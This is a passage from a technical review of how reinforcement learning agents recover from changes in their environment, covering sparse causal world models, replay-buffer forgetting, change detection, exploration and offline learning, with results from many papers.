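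Lei and colleagues tested this on two simulations. One was the video game Pong with changes such as friction in the middle of the field or a paddle that moves away from the ball. The other, CREATE, has balls that collide, climb ladders and are shot from cannons. They compared SPARTAN with an ordinary Transformer and with a model based on AdaRL and VCD that used a fixed sparse graph.

Each learned graph was scored by the number of arrows that would have to be corrected to get the true graph. The ordinary Transformer has no clear-cut arrows, so connections above a certain weight were counted as arrows, using the cut-off that gave the Transformer its best score.

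| | SPARTAN | Ordinary Transformer | Fixed sparse graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows to correct, Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| Arrows to correct, CREATE | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Prediction error, Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| Prediction error, CREATE | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |

SPARTAN's graphs were much more accurate, and its predictions were slightly better than the ordinary Transformer's. The model with the fixed sparse graph made the worst predictions in both simulations. The graph may not be the cause, because that model also used a simpler kind of network, but the result shows that a sparse graph alone doesn't make a model accurate.

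Each system then received five trajectories from a changed environment, but no information about what had changed. SPARTAN had the lowest prediction error after adapting. In environments it had trained on, its error was often as low as when Lei and colleagues told it which environment it was in. It also did best in new environments, but these were fairly close to the old ones. The new versions of Pong combined changes like those from training, such as gravity on one side of the field and a different bounce off the paddles. The new versions of CREATE had different numbers of objects, and any rule changes were ones SPARTAN had already seen.

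Lei and colleagues also tested the models without further training. They removed objects that had no influence on the object whose motion was being predicted, and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. In CREATE, the error changed by 138% for the ordinary Transformer, 74% for the fixed-graph model and less for SPARTAN. On recordings of real traffic, it changed by about 33% for the ordinary Transformer and less than 22% for SPARTAN. In Pong, where the true graph hardly varies from step to step, the fixed-graph model was also robust.

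SPARTAN can adapt only to changes that a token can represent. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the new environment contains completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports. An ordinary Transformer that updates all its parameters could learn such behaviour from enough data.

### New variables and new combinations

A change may also introduce something the old variables cannot describe. Yang and colleagues designed CSR to detect this. CSR adds a causal graph and AdaRL-style change parameters to Dreamer's world model, and responds to a new task in up to three steps.

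CSR first updates only the change parameters. If its prediction error falls below the level it reached at the end of its first task, it keeps its old variables and policy. Otherwise, it adds new variables. It searches for the best number to add using a score that rises as prediction error falls and drops by 0.01 for each added variable. It then trains the enlarged model with a penalty on the arrows, which removes variables that don't affect the observation, the reward or other variables. After adding variables, CSR also trains the policy further.

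Yang and colleagues tested CSR on four versions of CartPole, one after another. The second version changed the cart's mass and gravity. The third added friction between the cart and the track, which changed as the cart moved. The fourth allowed pushes of three strengths instead of one. The maximum score was 500.

| Task | CSR | AdaRL | Dreamer | Data CSR needed (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |
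| New mass and gravity | 500 | 468 | 398 | 2,000 |
| Added friction | 500 | 410 | 312 | 4,000 |
| More actions | 500 | 408 | 356 | 10,000 |

This is among the clearest evidence of faster recovery, because it is based on the score rather than prediction error. CSR needed between 4% and 20% of the data it had used for the original task. The saving over training a new agent may differ, since a new agent might need more or less than 50,000 steps on the later tasks. The search can be slow, because CSR has to train models of different sizes. In CartPole it added four variables, although friction is only one physical quantity.

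The Atari results were less decisive. CSR had the highest average score in all five games, but Alien was the only game in which its lead over every other agent was larger than the variation between runs. It scored 1,587 there, compared with 1,148 for AdaRL and 1,010 for Dreamer. CSR also adapted best when Yang and colleagues moved it from easy levels of CoinRun to harder ones with new enemies.

A new task may also combine parts that the agent already knows. WM3C, the system in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Huang, 2025), uses words to separate these parts. It divides the state into one group of variables for the task's verb and another for its object. For example, after learning to pick and place a ball and to pull a puck, it should need only a little practice to pick and place a puck.

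WM3C trained on 18 simulated robot tasks for 5 million steps in total. It then had 250,000 steps to adapt to each of nine new tasks, updating only the dynamics parts of its model, the policy and a few smaller components. The baselines were DreamerV3, which has a dense world model, and SAC, which has no world model. Both updated all their parameters.

WM3C had higher success rates than DreamerV3 on the seven tasks that combined familiar verbs and objects in new ways. Results were mixed on the other two, which involved an unfamiliar verb or object. WM3C had also learned the training tasks faster, some of them much faster, so part of its lead probably came from being a better agent before the change.

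Even so, the seven successes are weak evidence about sparse graphs. In WM3C, each group of variables can depend on the whole previous state. The sparsity penalty applies only to the choice of variables for predicting the image, the reward and the end of the episode. WM3C is therefore mainly a test of whether dividing the state into reusable parts helps.

### Predicting that nothing will move

All of these results depend on how good the dense baseline is. *Modeling What Changes* (Thakkar, Shah and Gote, September 2026) added a simpler baseline, which predicts that nothing will move.

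Their world model predicts how boxes move on a table when a robot pushes them. For each box i, a gate gi is 1 if the model expects the box to move and 0 otherwise. The predicted position and angle are

next pose of i = current pose of i + gi × Δi

where Δi is the predicted movement. If the gate is 0, the model copies the old pose exactly. The sparsity here is in how many boxes move in one step. The model does not learn a causal graph, and the tests did not change the physics, so the results are not directly about recovery. They do, however, show how a sparse model can beat a dense one without predicting movement well.

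Thakkar and colleagues compared it with a dense network that predicted every box's pose from scratch. They had each model predict 20 steps ahead, using each prediction as input for the next, and measured the average error over all the boxes.

| Number of boxes | Sparse model | Dense model | Predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.373 | about 1.27 | 0.277 |
| 5 | 0.293 | 1.097 | 0.180 |
| 8 | 0.182 | 1.170 | 0.108 |

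The sparse model's error was about 16% to 29% of the dense model's, but 35% to 69% higher than the error from predicting no change. When one of eight boxes moves, predicting no change gives the exact poses of the other seven. The dense network had to reproduce those seven poses at every step, and its small mistakes built up. For boxes that did move, the sparse model was no better than predicting no change.

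To find the source of the improvement, Thakkar and colleagues added the sparse model's features to the dense network one at a time. With three boxes, the single-step error fell from 0.367 to 0.239 when the network handled each box separately, and to 0.221 when it also predicted movements instead of poses. Adding the gate reduced the error to 0.116, the largest proportional improvement of the three. They ran this test only once for each number of boxes, and did not try a dense network that predicted movements for all boxes together.

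A planner that used the sparse model to push a box to a target succeeded in 23% of attempts. Choosing actions at random succeeded in 15%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The planner never succeeded with the dense model and always succeeded with a perfect simulator, so the failures came from the learned models.

Lei and colleagues did not report the no-change baseline for CREATE, where it would be worth including because walls, ladders and cannons stay where they are. It would be less useful for VCD's particles, which keep moving.

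### Why the results are hard to compare

The table lists the main test of each system.

| System | Change | New data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRL, as run by Yang and colleagues | CartPole's mass and gravity | 4,000 steps | Dreamer | Score of 468 against 398 |
| VCD | One particle can move only horizontally | One trajectory or more | Two dense models | Lower prediction error, mainly with little data |
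| SPARTAN | New rules or numbers of objects in two simulations | Five trajectories | Fine-tuned Transformer, fixed sparse graph | Lowest prediction error |
| CSR | Mass and gravity, then friction, then more actions | 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 steps | Dreamer, AdaRL and others | Score of 500 each time; best baseline 468, 410 and 408 |
| WM3C | New combinations of verbs and objects | 250,000 steps per task | Fine-tuned DreamerV3 and SAC | Higher success on seven familiar combinations, mixed on two others |
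| Sparse residual model | None; predictions 20 steps ahead | None | Dense model, predicting no change | Better than dense, worse than no change |

The largest problem is that the sparse systems updated less of their models than their baselines did. SPARTAN fitted a single token of 32 numbers in Pong and 64 in CREATE, while the ordinary Transformer updated its whole network from the same five trajectories. A large network can easily overfit so little data, whether or not its connections are sparse. VCD and WM3C also updated much less of their models than their baselines did.

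A dense model can also have a small set of parameters for changes. Suppose a dense model of KeyChest trains with food of ten different strengths and receives the strength as an input. If the food then changes to a strength between two of the training strengths, the model can adapt by estimating that one number from a few meals, even if it also has a false arrow from keys to health. It would probably recover faster than a sparse model that had to retrain all its mechanisms. To separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of updating few parameters, an experiment needs both a sparse and a dense model, each tested with a small update and a full one.

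Earlier experience of change also matters. VCD, SPARTAN and WM3C all trained on several environments or tasks before the test, and the test ones resembled these or recombined parts of them. This is a reasonable way to prepare an agent, but it shows little about an agent that has seen only one set of rules. CSR is closer to that case because it learned its tasks one at a time. Training on several environments also weakened one of VCD's baselines, a single dense model. That model had no information about which version of the simulation it was in, so it could learn only their average behaviour and had to start adapting from there.

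Some systems also received information that an agent would normally have to discover. SPARTAN's training examples came with environment labels and masks showing where each object was in the image. WM3C received the words describing each task, and Thakkar and colleagues trained their gate on data that recorded which boxes had moved. SPARTAN's baselines received the same objects, so the masks gave it no advantage over them, but the results don't show that SPARTAN could adapt as well if it had to find the objects itself.

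VCD and SPARTAN were tested only on prediction error. A model can have low average error and still be wrong about what matters for the return. For example, a KeyChest model could predict the player, keys, chests and lamp perfectly but miss that food has weakened, and the player would starve. A similar problem occurred in the first version of the box-pushing experiment. The sparse model predicted much better than the dense one, but planners using either model never succeeded and so did worse than random actions. The sparse model's gate had stayed shut in the unfamiliar states that the planner tried. Planning with the sparse model began to succeed only after Thakkar and colleagues changed the model's inputs and trained it on more varied data.

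### The closest tests of sparsity alone

Yang and colleagues ran the best test of whether causal structure speeds up recovery, comparing CSR on the Atari games with and without the masks that encode its causal graph. With the masks, CSR's return rose faster and reached a higher level. Both versions used the same world model, so this comparison is more convincing than one between CSR and a different agent.

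The improvement may come from the policy having fewer inputs to learn from, though, rather than from having fewer mechanisms to relearn, because the masks also remove variables that are irrelevant to the task. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to this removal. A dense model that discards irrelevant variables well might get much of the same benefit.

SPARTAN's test with removed objects comes close to isolating the effect of sparsity, because it compared SPARTAN with an ordinary Transformer, a similar network without the pressure to drop connections. The result is good evidence that sparse connections can make predictions less sensitive to irrelevant changes. It is not evidence of faster relearning, because neither model was trained further after the objects were removed.

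The comparison between SPARTAN and the fixed sparse graph can't show whether sparsity helps, because both models were sparse. Both also adapted by fitting a token, so the update method doesn't explain SPARTAN's advantage. But they used different kinds of network, so the advantage could have come from choosing a new graph at every step or from being a Transformer.

Lei and colleagues did not test the ordinary Transformer with SPARTAN's update. In that test, the Transformer would keep all its connections and fit one new token to the same five trajectories, with the rest of the network fixed. If it adapted as well as SPARTAN, the small update would explain SPARTAN's speed. If it did clearly worse, sparsity would be the more likely explanation.

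## What slows retraining after a change, and what speeds it up?

After a change, an agent has to relearn from stored experience that is mostly out of date. It may also notice the change late, try too few new actions to find what now works, or have a network that no longer learns well. A sparse causal model doesn't remove any of these obstacles, but most of the remedies could work alongside such a model.

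### Old experience in the replay buffer

World models usually train on random samples from a replay buffer. The mixture keeps the model from forgetting places the agent seldom visits, but after a change the model keeps training on old samples that reflect the old rule. If an agent stored 150,000 steps before the change and samples uniformly from all its experience, then after 30,000 new steps, five out of six training samples still come from before the change. Where old and new samples conflict, a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict their average, which is wrong under both rules.

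Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found this effect in DreamerV2 on the LoCA test, where the reward at T1 falls from 4 to 1 and the reward at T2 stays at 2. With a large buffer, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, which is the average that an equal mix of old and new samples would give. Because 2.5 is more than 2, the agent had no reason to switch to T2. With a small buffer, the model correctly predicted about 1 at T1 but forgot the reward at T2, because new samples from around T1 had replaced all the others.

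Their remedy, local forgetting, deletes old samples only in places where new ones arrive. The agent first acts at random, and a network learns to represent states so that those one step apart are close together and others are further apart. When a new sample arrives, the program looks for stored samples within a fixed distance of it. If it finds too many, it deletes the oldest of them. It therefore keeps samples from places the agent no longer visits.

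The program also deletes correct samples, because it doesn't check whether a sample contradicts the new ones. This does little harm, since a newer sample from nearby replaces each deleted sample. On Mountain Car, the agent with local forgetting adapted while storing about 30,000 samples. Agents with ordinary buffers did not adapt, even when they stored all 4.5 million.

The tests changed only rewards. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that a change in dynamics can alter the distances between states, so the agent would have to keep updating its measure of distance. If someone locks a door, for example, two neighbouring rooms may become many steps apart. The initial random behaviour also has to reach most of the environment, which is unlikely in a large one.

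### Deleting almost everything

A change in gravity affects movement everywhere, so there is less reason to delete old experience one place at a time. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* describes CAWM, a version of DreamerV3 that controls a simulated two-legged walker. When CAWM detects a change, it cuts its buffer from about 150,000 steps of experience to the latest 10,000, which new experience soon replaces. It continues to train its existing networks.

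To detect a change, CAWM monitors the error of its own world model with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. Every 100 frames it calculates

z = (current error − average recent error) / standard deviation of recent errors
S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The experiments used k = 0.5 and h = 8, and compared each reading with 100 earlier ones. If the error jumps by 2.5 standard deviations and stays there, S rises by 2 per reading and passes 8 on the fifth, about 500 frames after the change. A single bad reading of the same size adds 2, and then S falls back, because ordinary readings lower it by 0.5 on average.

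The recent average moves as the agent learns, so the test doesn't flag slow improvement or decline. For the same reason, it could miss a joint that wears out gradually. The experiments covered only abrupt changes.

To compare ways of responding to a change, the experimenter trained one agent for 150,000 frames, saved it with its buffer, and ran three copies through the same change. The first copy continued training as before. For the second, the experimenter replaced the dynamics model with an untrained one but kept the policy and the observation encoder. For the third, the experimenter deleted the old experience, as CAWM does. The table gives average returns over three seeds.

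| Change | Frames since the change | Continued training | Fresh dynamics model | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0 to 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| | All 90,000 | 260 | 351 | 414 |
| Motor strength halved | 0 to 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |
| | All 90,000 | 173 | 354 | 404 |

The agent that continued training did not recover from either change. The agent with a fresh model saw its performance drop sharply while it learned the dynamics from scratch, then nearly caught up with the agent that forgot. The remaining gap was within the variation between seeds, so forgetting made recovery faster without raising final performance.

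The paper attributes the failure of continued training to old data, but it doesn't make clear whether the fresh-model agent kept its old data. It presents the fresh model as a replacement for forgetting, which suggests that this agent kept the data. It also claims that the two agents differ only in whether they discard the learned dynamics, which suggests that both deleted the data. If the fresh model trained on the old data and still reached 441, old data alone can't explain why continued training stayed at 256.

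Forgetting did worse than continued training after a milder change. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that continued training recovered to about 900, roughly its return before the change, while the agent that forgot levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still accurate enough to be useful. The return of 459 under doubled gravity was only about half of 900, although stronger gravity may also have lowered the best possible return.

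In all these comparisons, the agents responded at the exact moment of the change. When CAWM had to detect doubled gravity itself, it did so 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no earlier false alarms. Its lead over continued training was as large as when it responded immediately. This is encouraging, but it comes from one task and three runs that all started from the same trained agent.

### Changes that leave no trace

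CUSUM can detect a change only if it affects what the agent is already doing. If KeyChest's button breaks but the player never presses it, the world model's errors don't change, and the fault goes undetected until a new task requires the lamp.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant if it leaves the probabilities of everything the agent observes under its current policy unchanged. More data from the same policy cannot reveal such a change, so the agent has to act differently to detect it. Their agents control simulated robots and vehicles in which one motor may have weakened. Each agent can run a few tests before it learns what its next task will be.

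A test sends commands to one motor and records the response. The agent subtracts the response it would expect from a healthy motor, which leaves a difference r. It compares r with h, the difference that a fault of known size would cause:

score = (r · h) / ‖h‖

The score is near zero for a healthy motor and near the length of h for a motor with the known fault. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each motor has failed, then picks the test that should give the largest reduction in expected loss per unit of cost.

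The agent also uses the score to estimate roughly how weak the motor is. If the known fault leaves 35% of normal strength and the score is halfway between healthy and faulty, the motor has about 67.5% of its strength left. The agent uses this estimate only when the test indicates that a fault in that motor is more likely than no fault, because noise in a healthy motor's response could otherwise look like a small weakness.

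To compensate, the agent multiplies its commands to the motor by

c = E[G] / E[G²]

where G is the motor's uncertain strength as a share of normal. If the agent is sure that the motor has half its strength, c is 2. If half strength and full strength are equally likely, c is only 1.2, because doubling the commands to a healthy motor would be a large mistake. The agent then calculates a cautious estimate of its return on each possible task, and switches to a safe fallback policy if the estimate is too low.

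In the main comparison, the method detected 76% of faults, against 60% for the best of seven other ways of choosing tests, and its average delay was about 12% shorter. Results varied between robots. The method detected 75% of faults in a running cheetah, against 33.5% for the next best method, but only 16.5% in a humanoid, where another method detected 24%. When the agent could run only two tests, the method detected about 20% of faults. Its advantage was largest for severe faults and disappeared for mild ones, whose effects are hard to distinguish from noise.

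The rule for ignoring weak evidence made the agent very cautious. In one experiment, the agent used the fallback in 64% of cases with the rule and 15% without it. All this extra caution made it only slightly more reliable, as its return fell short of the cautious estimate 27% of the time with the rule and 29% without it. Estimates of motor strength did improve.

### Regular checks with a guarantee

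Nguyen and Huynh's agent needs a list of possible faults and assumes that at most one has occurred. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) makes no such assumption. It adds a change detector to an ordinary learning algorithm. The algorithm learns normally in most episodes, but at regular intervals DARLING takes over for one episode, acts at random, and uses the results only to check for changes.

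In an environment with a limited number of states, DARLING keeps a separate record for every combination of state, action and time step. Each record contains the rewards received and how often each possible next state followed. A statistical test checks each record for a shift in its average. If any test detects a shift, DARLING clears all the records and restarts the learning algorithm.

For environments that change abruptly and then stay the same for a while, Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, DARLING's dynamic regret grows no faster than

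√(S A H³ N T)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, N the number of changes and T the number of episodes. Four times as many changes would therefore double the bound. They also proved that no algorithm can have a lower rate of growth in the worst case. DARLING doesn't need to know how many changes to expect. An earlier method called MASTER had claimed a guarantee without this knowledge too, but Gerogiannis and colleagues found an error in its proof that they believe cannot be fixed. They also calculated that MASTER's detector would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before it could raise an alarm.

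DARLING's guarantee requires that random actions reach every state with at least a minimum probability, and that changes be far enough apart for the detector to collect enough data between them. The first condition fails in practice wherever success takes a long sequence of correct choices. For instance, a random KeyChest player would often starve before reaching a distant chest.

In tests on ten environments, DARLING earned more reward than the other methods, even when the environment changed an average of up to 659 times in 50,000 episodes. The guarantee probably doesn't explain that result. For a game with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula for the checking interval gives one check about every 2,600 episodes until the first restart. With 659 changes, or one about every 76 episodes, more than 30 changes would pass between checks. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge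 that almost all their experiments violate the theorem's conditions.

### Too little exploration

An agent that knows about a change still has to find out what to do instead. *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2019) explains why a well-trained agent is bad at this. Many robot policies choose an average action and add random variation. Training in an unchanging environment gradually removes the variation, because mistakes reduce reward. If the environment then changes, the agent keeps repeating actions that no longer work. It rarely finds a better one, so it gets little signal that more variation would help.

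Suppose the only rewarded actions now lie between 10 and 11 units away from the agent's average action. With a standard deviation of 1, the agent will practically never try one. The best standard deviation is about 10.5, which gives a success on about 2% of attempts. The agent doesn't know the distance, so Lin and colleagues derive the standard deviation from the agent's chance of success:

σ = w / (√(2πe) × V)

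where w is the width of the rewarded range and V is the expected return on a scale from 0 to 1. If V falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the agent varies its actions eight times as much. The formula is exact only for a single decision whose rewarded range is narrow and far away. For longer tasks, Lin and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the best variation still rises as the expected return falls, and they train the agent to learn the relationship.

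The method in *Tracking Drift* adjusts exploration for a wider range of tasks. Several common algorithms give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a weight λ that determines how much randomness is worth. According to the paper's analysis, the loss at each step is at most about

C₁ξ / λ + C₂λ

where ξ measures how much the best policy has just changed, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of adapting too slowly and the second is the cost of needless randomness. The sum is smallest when λ = √(C₁ξ / C₂), so an environment that changes four times as fast calls for twice the weight on randomness.

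The agent can't observe ξ, so it uses the errors in its own predictions of future reward, which tend to grow when those predictions become outdated. At each update, it takes the 90th-percentile error and raises or lowers λ accordingly.

The experiments covered twelve tasks and four learning algorithms. The table gives average recovery times after abrupt changes, as a share of all training steps.

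| Learning algorithm | Usual exploration | Adjusted exploration |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.96% | 7.74% |
| PPO | 12.12% | 8.43% |
| SQL | 15.73% | 9.73% |
| MEow | 11.58% | 6.42% |

Adjusting exploration sped up recovery in every combination of task and algorithm. Part of the gain came from better learning in general, since SAC with adjusted exploration earned 13% to 24% more reward over a run even when nothing changed. On one set of simulated robots, abrupt changes reduced SAC's total reward by 33% compared with a stable environment, and adjusting exploration lowered this drop only to 30%. The drop shrank from 27% to 3% for MEow but grew slightly for PPO, from 25% to 27%.

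### Networks that stop learning

Good data and enough exploration don't help if the network has become slow to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained standard deep networks on long series of tasks. The networks gradually lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things, until they learned no better than shallow ones. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns the new task but loses the old one. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values, so that some units can always learn something new.

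The CAWM results suggest that lost plasticity is not always what limits an agent. The agent that kept its trained dynamics model but deleted old data eventually performed as well as one with a fresh model, so the old network could evidently still learn. But the test covered a single change and a fairly short training run, whereas plasticity declines over many tasks. An agent that changes environment hundreds of times might benefit much more from resets.

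Training can also break down for reasons unrelated to a change in the environment. *Tracking Drift* cites two 2026 studies of offline reinforcement learning in which learning to predict future reward became unstable. Their remedies act on replay, the size of gradients or the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates). More exploration would not fix this kind of failure, and large prediction errors caused by unstable training could make the agent explore more when its environment has not changed.

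### Fast adaptation or old skills

Deleting old experience makes sense only if the old conditions will not return. Balloch's 2025 dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, treats fast adaptation and the preservation of useful knowledge as parts of one problem. It argues that an agent needs to seek out and prioritise relevant new experience, and that its knowledge should be structured so it can update some parts without disturbing others.

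In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested agents in environments where earlier conditions returned. A simulated cheetah lost its back leg, recovered it, lost its front leg and so on, with a change every million steps. They measured forgetting as the drop in an agent's reward between leaving a condition and returning to it, relative to how much the agent had learned in that condition.

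One way to protect old skills is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to the training loss for changing parameters that mattered in earlier conditions:

penalty = Σ (λ / 2) × Fi × (θi − θi\*)²

θi is the current value of a parameter, θi\* is its value after the earlier training, Fi is an estimate of how much the old behaviour depended on it, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Another way to preserve the old behaviour is to keep mixing old experience into training.

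On the cheetah, mixing in old experience gave the least forgetting, 0.173 compared with 0.242 for PPO, which has no protection against forgetting. But the agent's final reward was only 505, compared with 2,079 for PPO. EWC made almost no difference to either number. On a four-legged robot with the same kind of damage, EWC increased the reward from 3,282 to 3,645 and reduced forgetting from 0.022 to 0.008. So there isn't always a trade-off between speed and memory, and low forgetting can mean that an agent had learned little. These agents were also told when each change occurred, so they didn't have to detect it.

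Retraining a real robot can also be dangerous. The cheetah had a speed limit. PPO broke it far more often than a version of EWC that subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation. That version's total violations fell from about 7,400 to 390, but its final reward was about a fifth lower than PPO's.

### Combining these remedies with a sparse causal model

None of these methods requires a causal graph. Local forgetting and CAWM change the training data, DARLING determines when to restart, *Tracking Drift* adjusts randomness, and continual backpropagation resets parts of a network. Each could therefore work with a sparse causal model, and a model with separate mechanisms could make some of them more precise.

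CAWM detects changes by monitoring one error for its whole model, but testing each mechanism separately could detect a change sooner. Suppose a model has nine mechanisms whose errors vary independently by the same amount, and one error jumps by three of its own standard deviations. The standard deviation of the total is three times as large, so the total jumps by only one of its standard deviations. With CAWM's settings, a test on the total would raise an alarm after 17 readings, while a separate test on the changed mechanism would need only four and would also show which mechanism had changed. However, nine tests give more false alarms than one, so each would need a somewhat higher threshold.

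An agent that knows which mechanism has changed could also delete less of its old data. If KeyChest's food weakens, old records are wrong about how meals affect the player's health but still correct about walking, keys and the lamp. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues did something similar in their versions of PlaNet and DreamerV2, which blanked out old rewards but kept the movements recorded with them. Deleting less might have avoided part of CAWM's loss after the milder change in gravity, at least for whatever gravity doesn't affect.

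Exploration could also be more selective. *Tracking Drift* sets one level of randomness for everything the agent does. If a player's model shows that only food has changed, the player could try eating at several levels of health and otherwise behave as before. For dormant changes, Nguyen and Huynh's agent already explores selectively, testing one motor at a time and treating the others as healthy.

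These remedies also affect how sparse models should be evaluated. A dense agent that keeps training on a full buffer may recover slowly because of its old data, and CAWM improved on such an agent without using a causal graph. If researchers compare this kind of agent with a sparse model that adapts only to new data, they may credit sparsity with a gain that deleting old samples would have produced. A fairer test would give both agents the same rule for old experience and the same signal that a change has occurred.

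## Why does a frozen agent do worse in a changed environment than it did in training?

An agent with fixed parameters can't retrain to correct its mistakes, and one bad action often leads to a situation where its next action is worse.

### How small errors build up

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step along a path beside a ditch. The path was dry in training, so the robot never fell in. Now the path is slippery, and on 5% of steps the robot slides into the ditch, where it earns nothing. If it climbs straight out, it loses one reward per slide. If it stays there because it never learned what to do in a ditch, it loses every reward it would have earned after the first slide.

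The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, an endless walk on the dry floor is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. On the slippery floor, the walk is worth about 95 for the robot that climbs out of the ditch and about 17 for the robot that stays in it. Both robots face the same change in dynamics, so nearly all of the larger loss comes from how the policy behaves in an unfamiliar state.

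A standard result limits how much return a fixed policy can lose when only the dynamics change:

loss ≤ γ ε Rmax / (1 − γ)²

Rewards run from 0 to Rmax. For a given state and action, the total variation distance between the old and new transitions is the share of probability that the change moves from some next states to others. This distance is 0.05 for the slippery floor, and ε is its largest value over all states and actions.

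The formula follows from assuming the worst at every step. With probability ε, the agent lands in the wrong next state and can lose all later rewards. These are worth at most Rmax / (1 − γ), discounted by γ because they start one step later. The same loss can happen at each later step, and adding up the discounted losses gives the other factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

With ε at 0.05 and Rmax at 1, the bound is 4.5 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, it is 495 out of a possible 100, so it rules nothing out. It can exceed the whole return because it charges the full price for every slide, even if the robot is already in the ditch. Charging only for the first slide gives a tighter bound:

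loss ≤ γ ε Rmax / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))]

This bound is 3.1 when γ is 0.9 and 83 when γ is 0.99. The robot that stays in the ditch loses exactly these amounts, so no tighter bound can be derived from γ, ε and Rmax alone.

Both bounds compare the policy's return in the new environment with its return in the old one. If the policy was the best one in the old environment, its regret in the new one can be up to twice the bound, because the change may also have created opportunities that the policy misses.

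Sparse changes don't make the bounds tighter either. If KeyChest's food restores half as much health, every meal leads to a different health level than before, so ε is 1. It doesn't matter that meals are rare and the other mechanisms are unchanged, because ε measures only the largest change anywhere.

Training fits a policy to the states the agent visits, so in unfamiliar states the network's output is a guess. Many agents also choose the action with the highest value estimate, which is a prediction of the return that will follow. This makes bad guesses more harmful because it favors actions whose value is overestimated. Suppose four actions in an unfamiliar state are all worth 5, and each estimate is either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability and independently of the others. In 15 cases out of 16, at least one action appears to be worth 7, so the agent picks an action it overestimates.

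An agent that keeps learning would try an action it overrates, get less reward than it expected and correct its estimate. Ni and colleagues point out that offline reinforcement learning has no such step, so errors can compound during deployment. Most offline methods keep the agent close to the logged actions, which avoids some bad choices but gives the agent little training for states outside the log.

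### When logs mislead about cause and effect

Logged data can also give wrong estimates for situations that appear in the log thousands of times. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain why an agent that learns from its own actions avoids this problem. They compare two probabilities:

P(reward | action, observations) and P(reward | do(action), observations)

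An agent can learn directly from data only how often a reward followed an action. To choose well, it needs to know how often the reward would follow if someone set the action, regardless of what would normally have determined it.

When an agent learns from its own actions, the two probabilities are equal. They could differ if the reward influenced the action, or if a hidden variable influenced both, which is called confounding. Neither can happen here, because the action comes before the reward and the agent's policy chose it using only the agent's observations.

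The argument depends on a condition that Schulte and Poupart call observation-equivalence, which requires the policy that produced the data and the policy that learns from them to use the same observations. A replay buffer meets this condition because the agent's earlier policies had the same inputs as its current one. An agent that acts on its memory but later trains on single observations would violate it. Logs from someone else can also meet the condition. AlphaGo first learned from games between human masters, who could see the whole board, as AlphaGo could. The condition fails if human drivers brake when they see brake lights ahead but the log records only the cars' positions and speeds.

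Schulte and Poupart give an example from sport. Half the time a player is healthy, half the time the player is close to the goal, and half the time the opposing goalkeeper is injured, all independently. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and then scores if the goalkeeper is injured. A coach who doesn't know which players are injured sees half of all shots go in. If the coach orders a player near the goal to shoot, the chance of scoring is only a quarter, not the half the coach would expect, because half of those players are injured and would miss. The player knows about the injury and so doesn't overestimate the chance. The coach's estimate would also be right if health affected only the decision to shoot and not the result.

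More logs would only make the coach more certain of the wrong number. They could also hide a change. If only a quarter of players are now healthy, a shot the coach orders near the goal succeeds one time in eight. But healthy players still take all the shots in the log, so half of those still go in.

From this, Schulte and Poupart conclude that causal models have the most to offer in offline reinforcement learning. Their argument is convincing for estimating the effects of actions in the environment that produced the data, but it doesn't show that online agents are safe from shifts. KeyChest's false arrow from keys to health came from the player's own experience, and it misleads the player once the food moves. This example doesn't contradict their argument, because the arrow connects two state variables and neither is an action.

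### Offline and online training on new game levels

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) measured how agents trained on logs cope with new situations. They used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. Six offline methods learned from logs of a million steps of play by agents fully trained with PPO, a standard online method. The logs came from 200 levels of each game, and the test used 100 new levels.

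All six earned less than PPO on the new levels, but they also earned less on the 200 training levels, so the change explains only part of their poor performance in deployment. Behavioural cloning, which copies the logged action, did best of the six. It stayed ahead even when half of the data came from a weaker player, although offline reinforcement learning is supposed to have an advantage with such data. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested the agents on a single level, most methods did about as well as PPO in most games, so the trouble came from having to learn many levels at once.

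The comparison was uneven because the PPO agents had practised for much longer than the million steps in the log. However, ten times as much data from the same 200 levels raised the scores only slightly, because extra games on familiar levels mostly repeat what the log already contains. Spreading a million steps over more levels, up to 100,000, improved performance on new levels much more, while performance on the training levels hardly changed.

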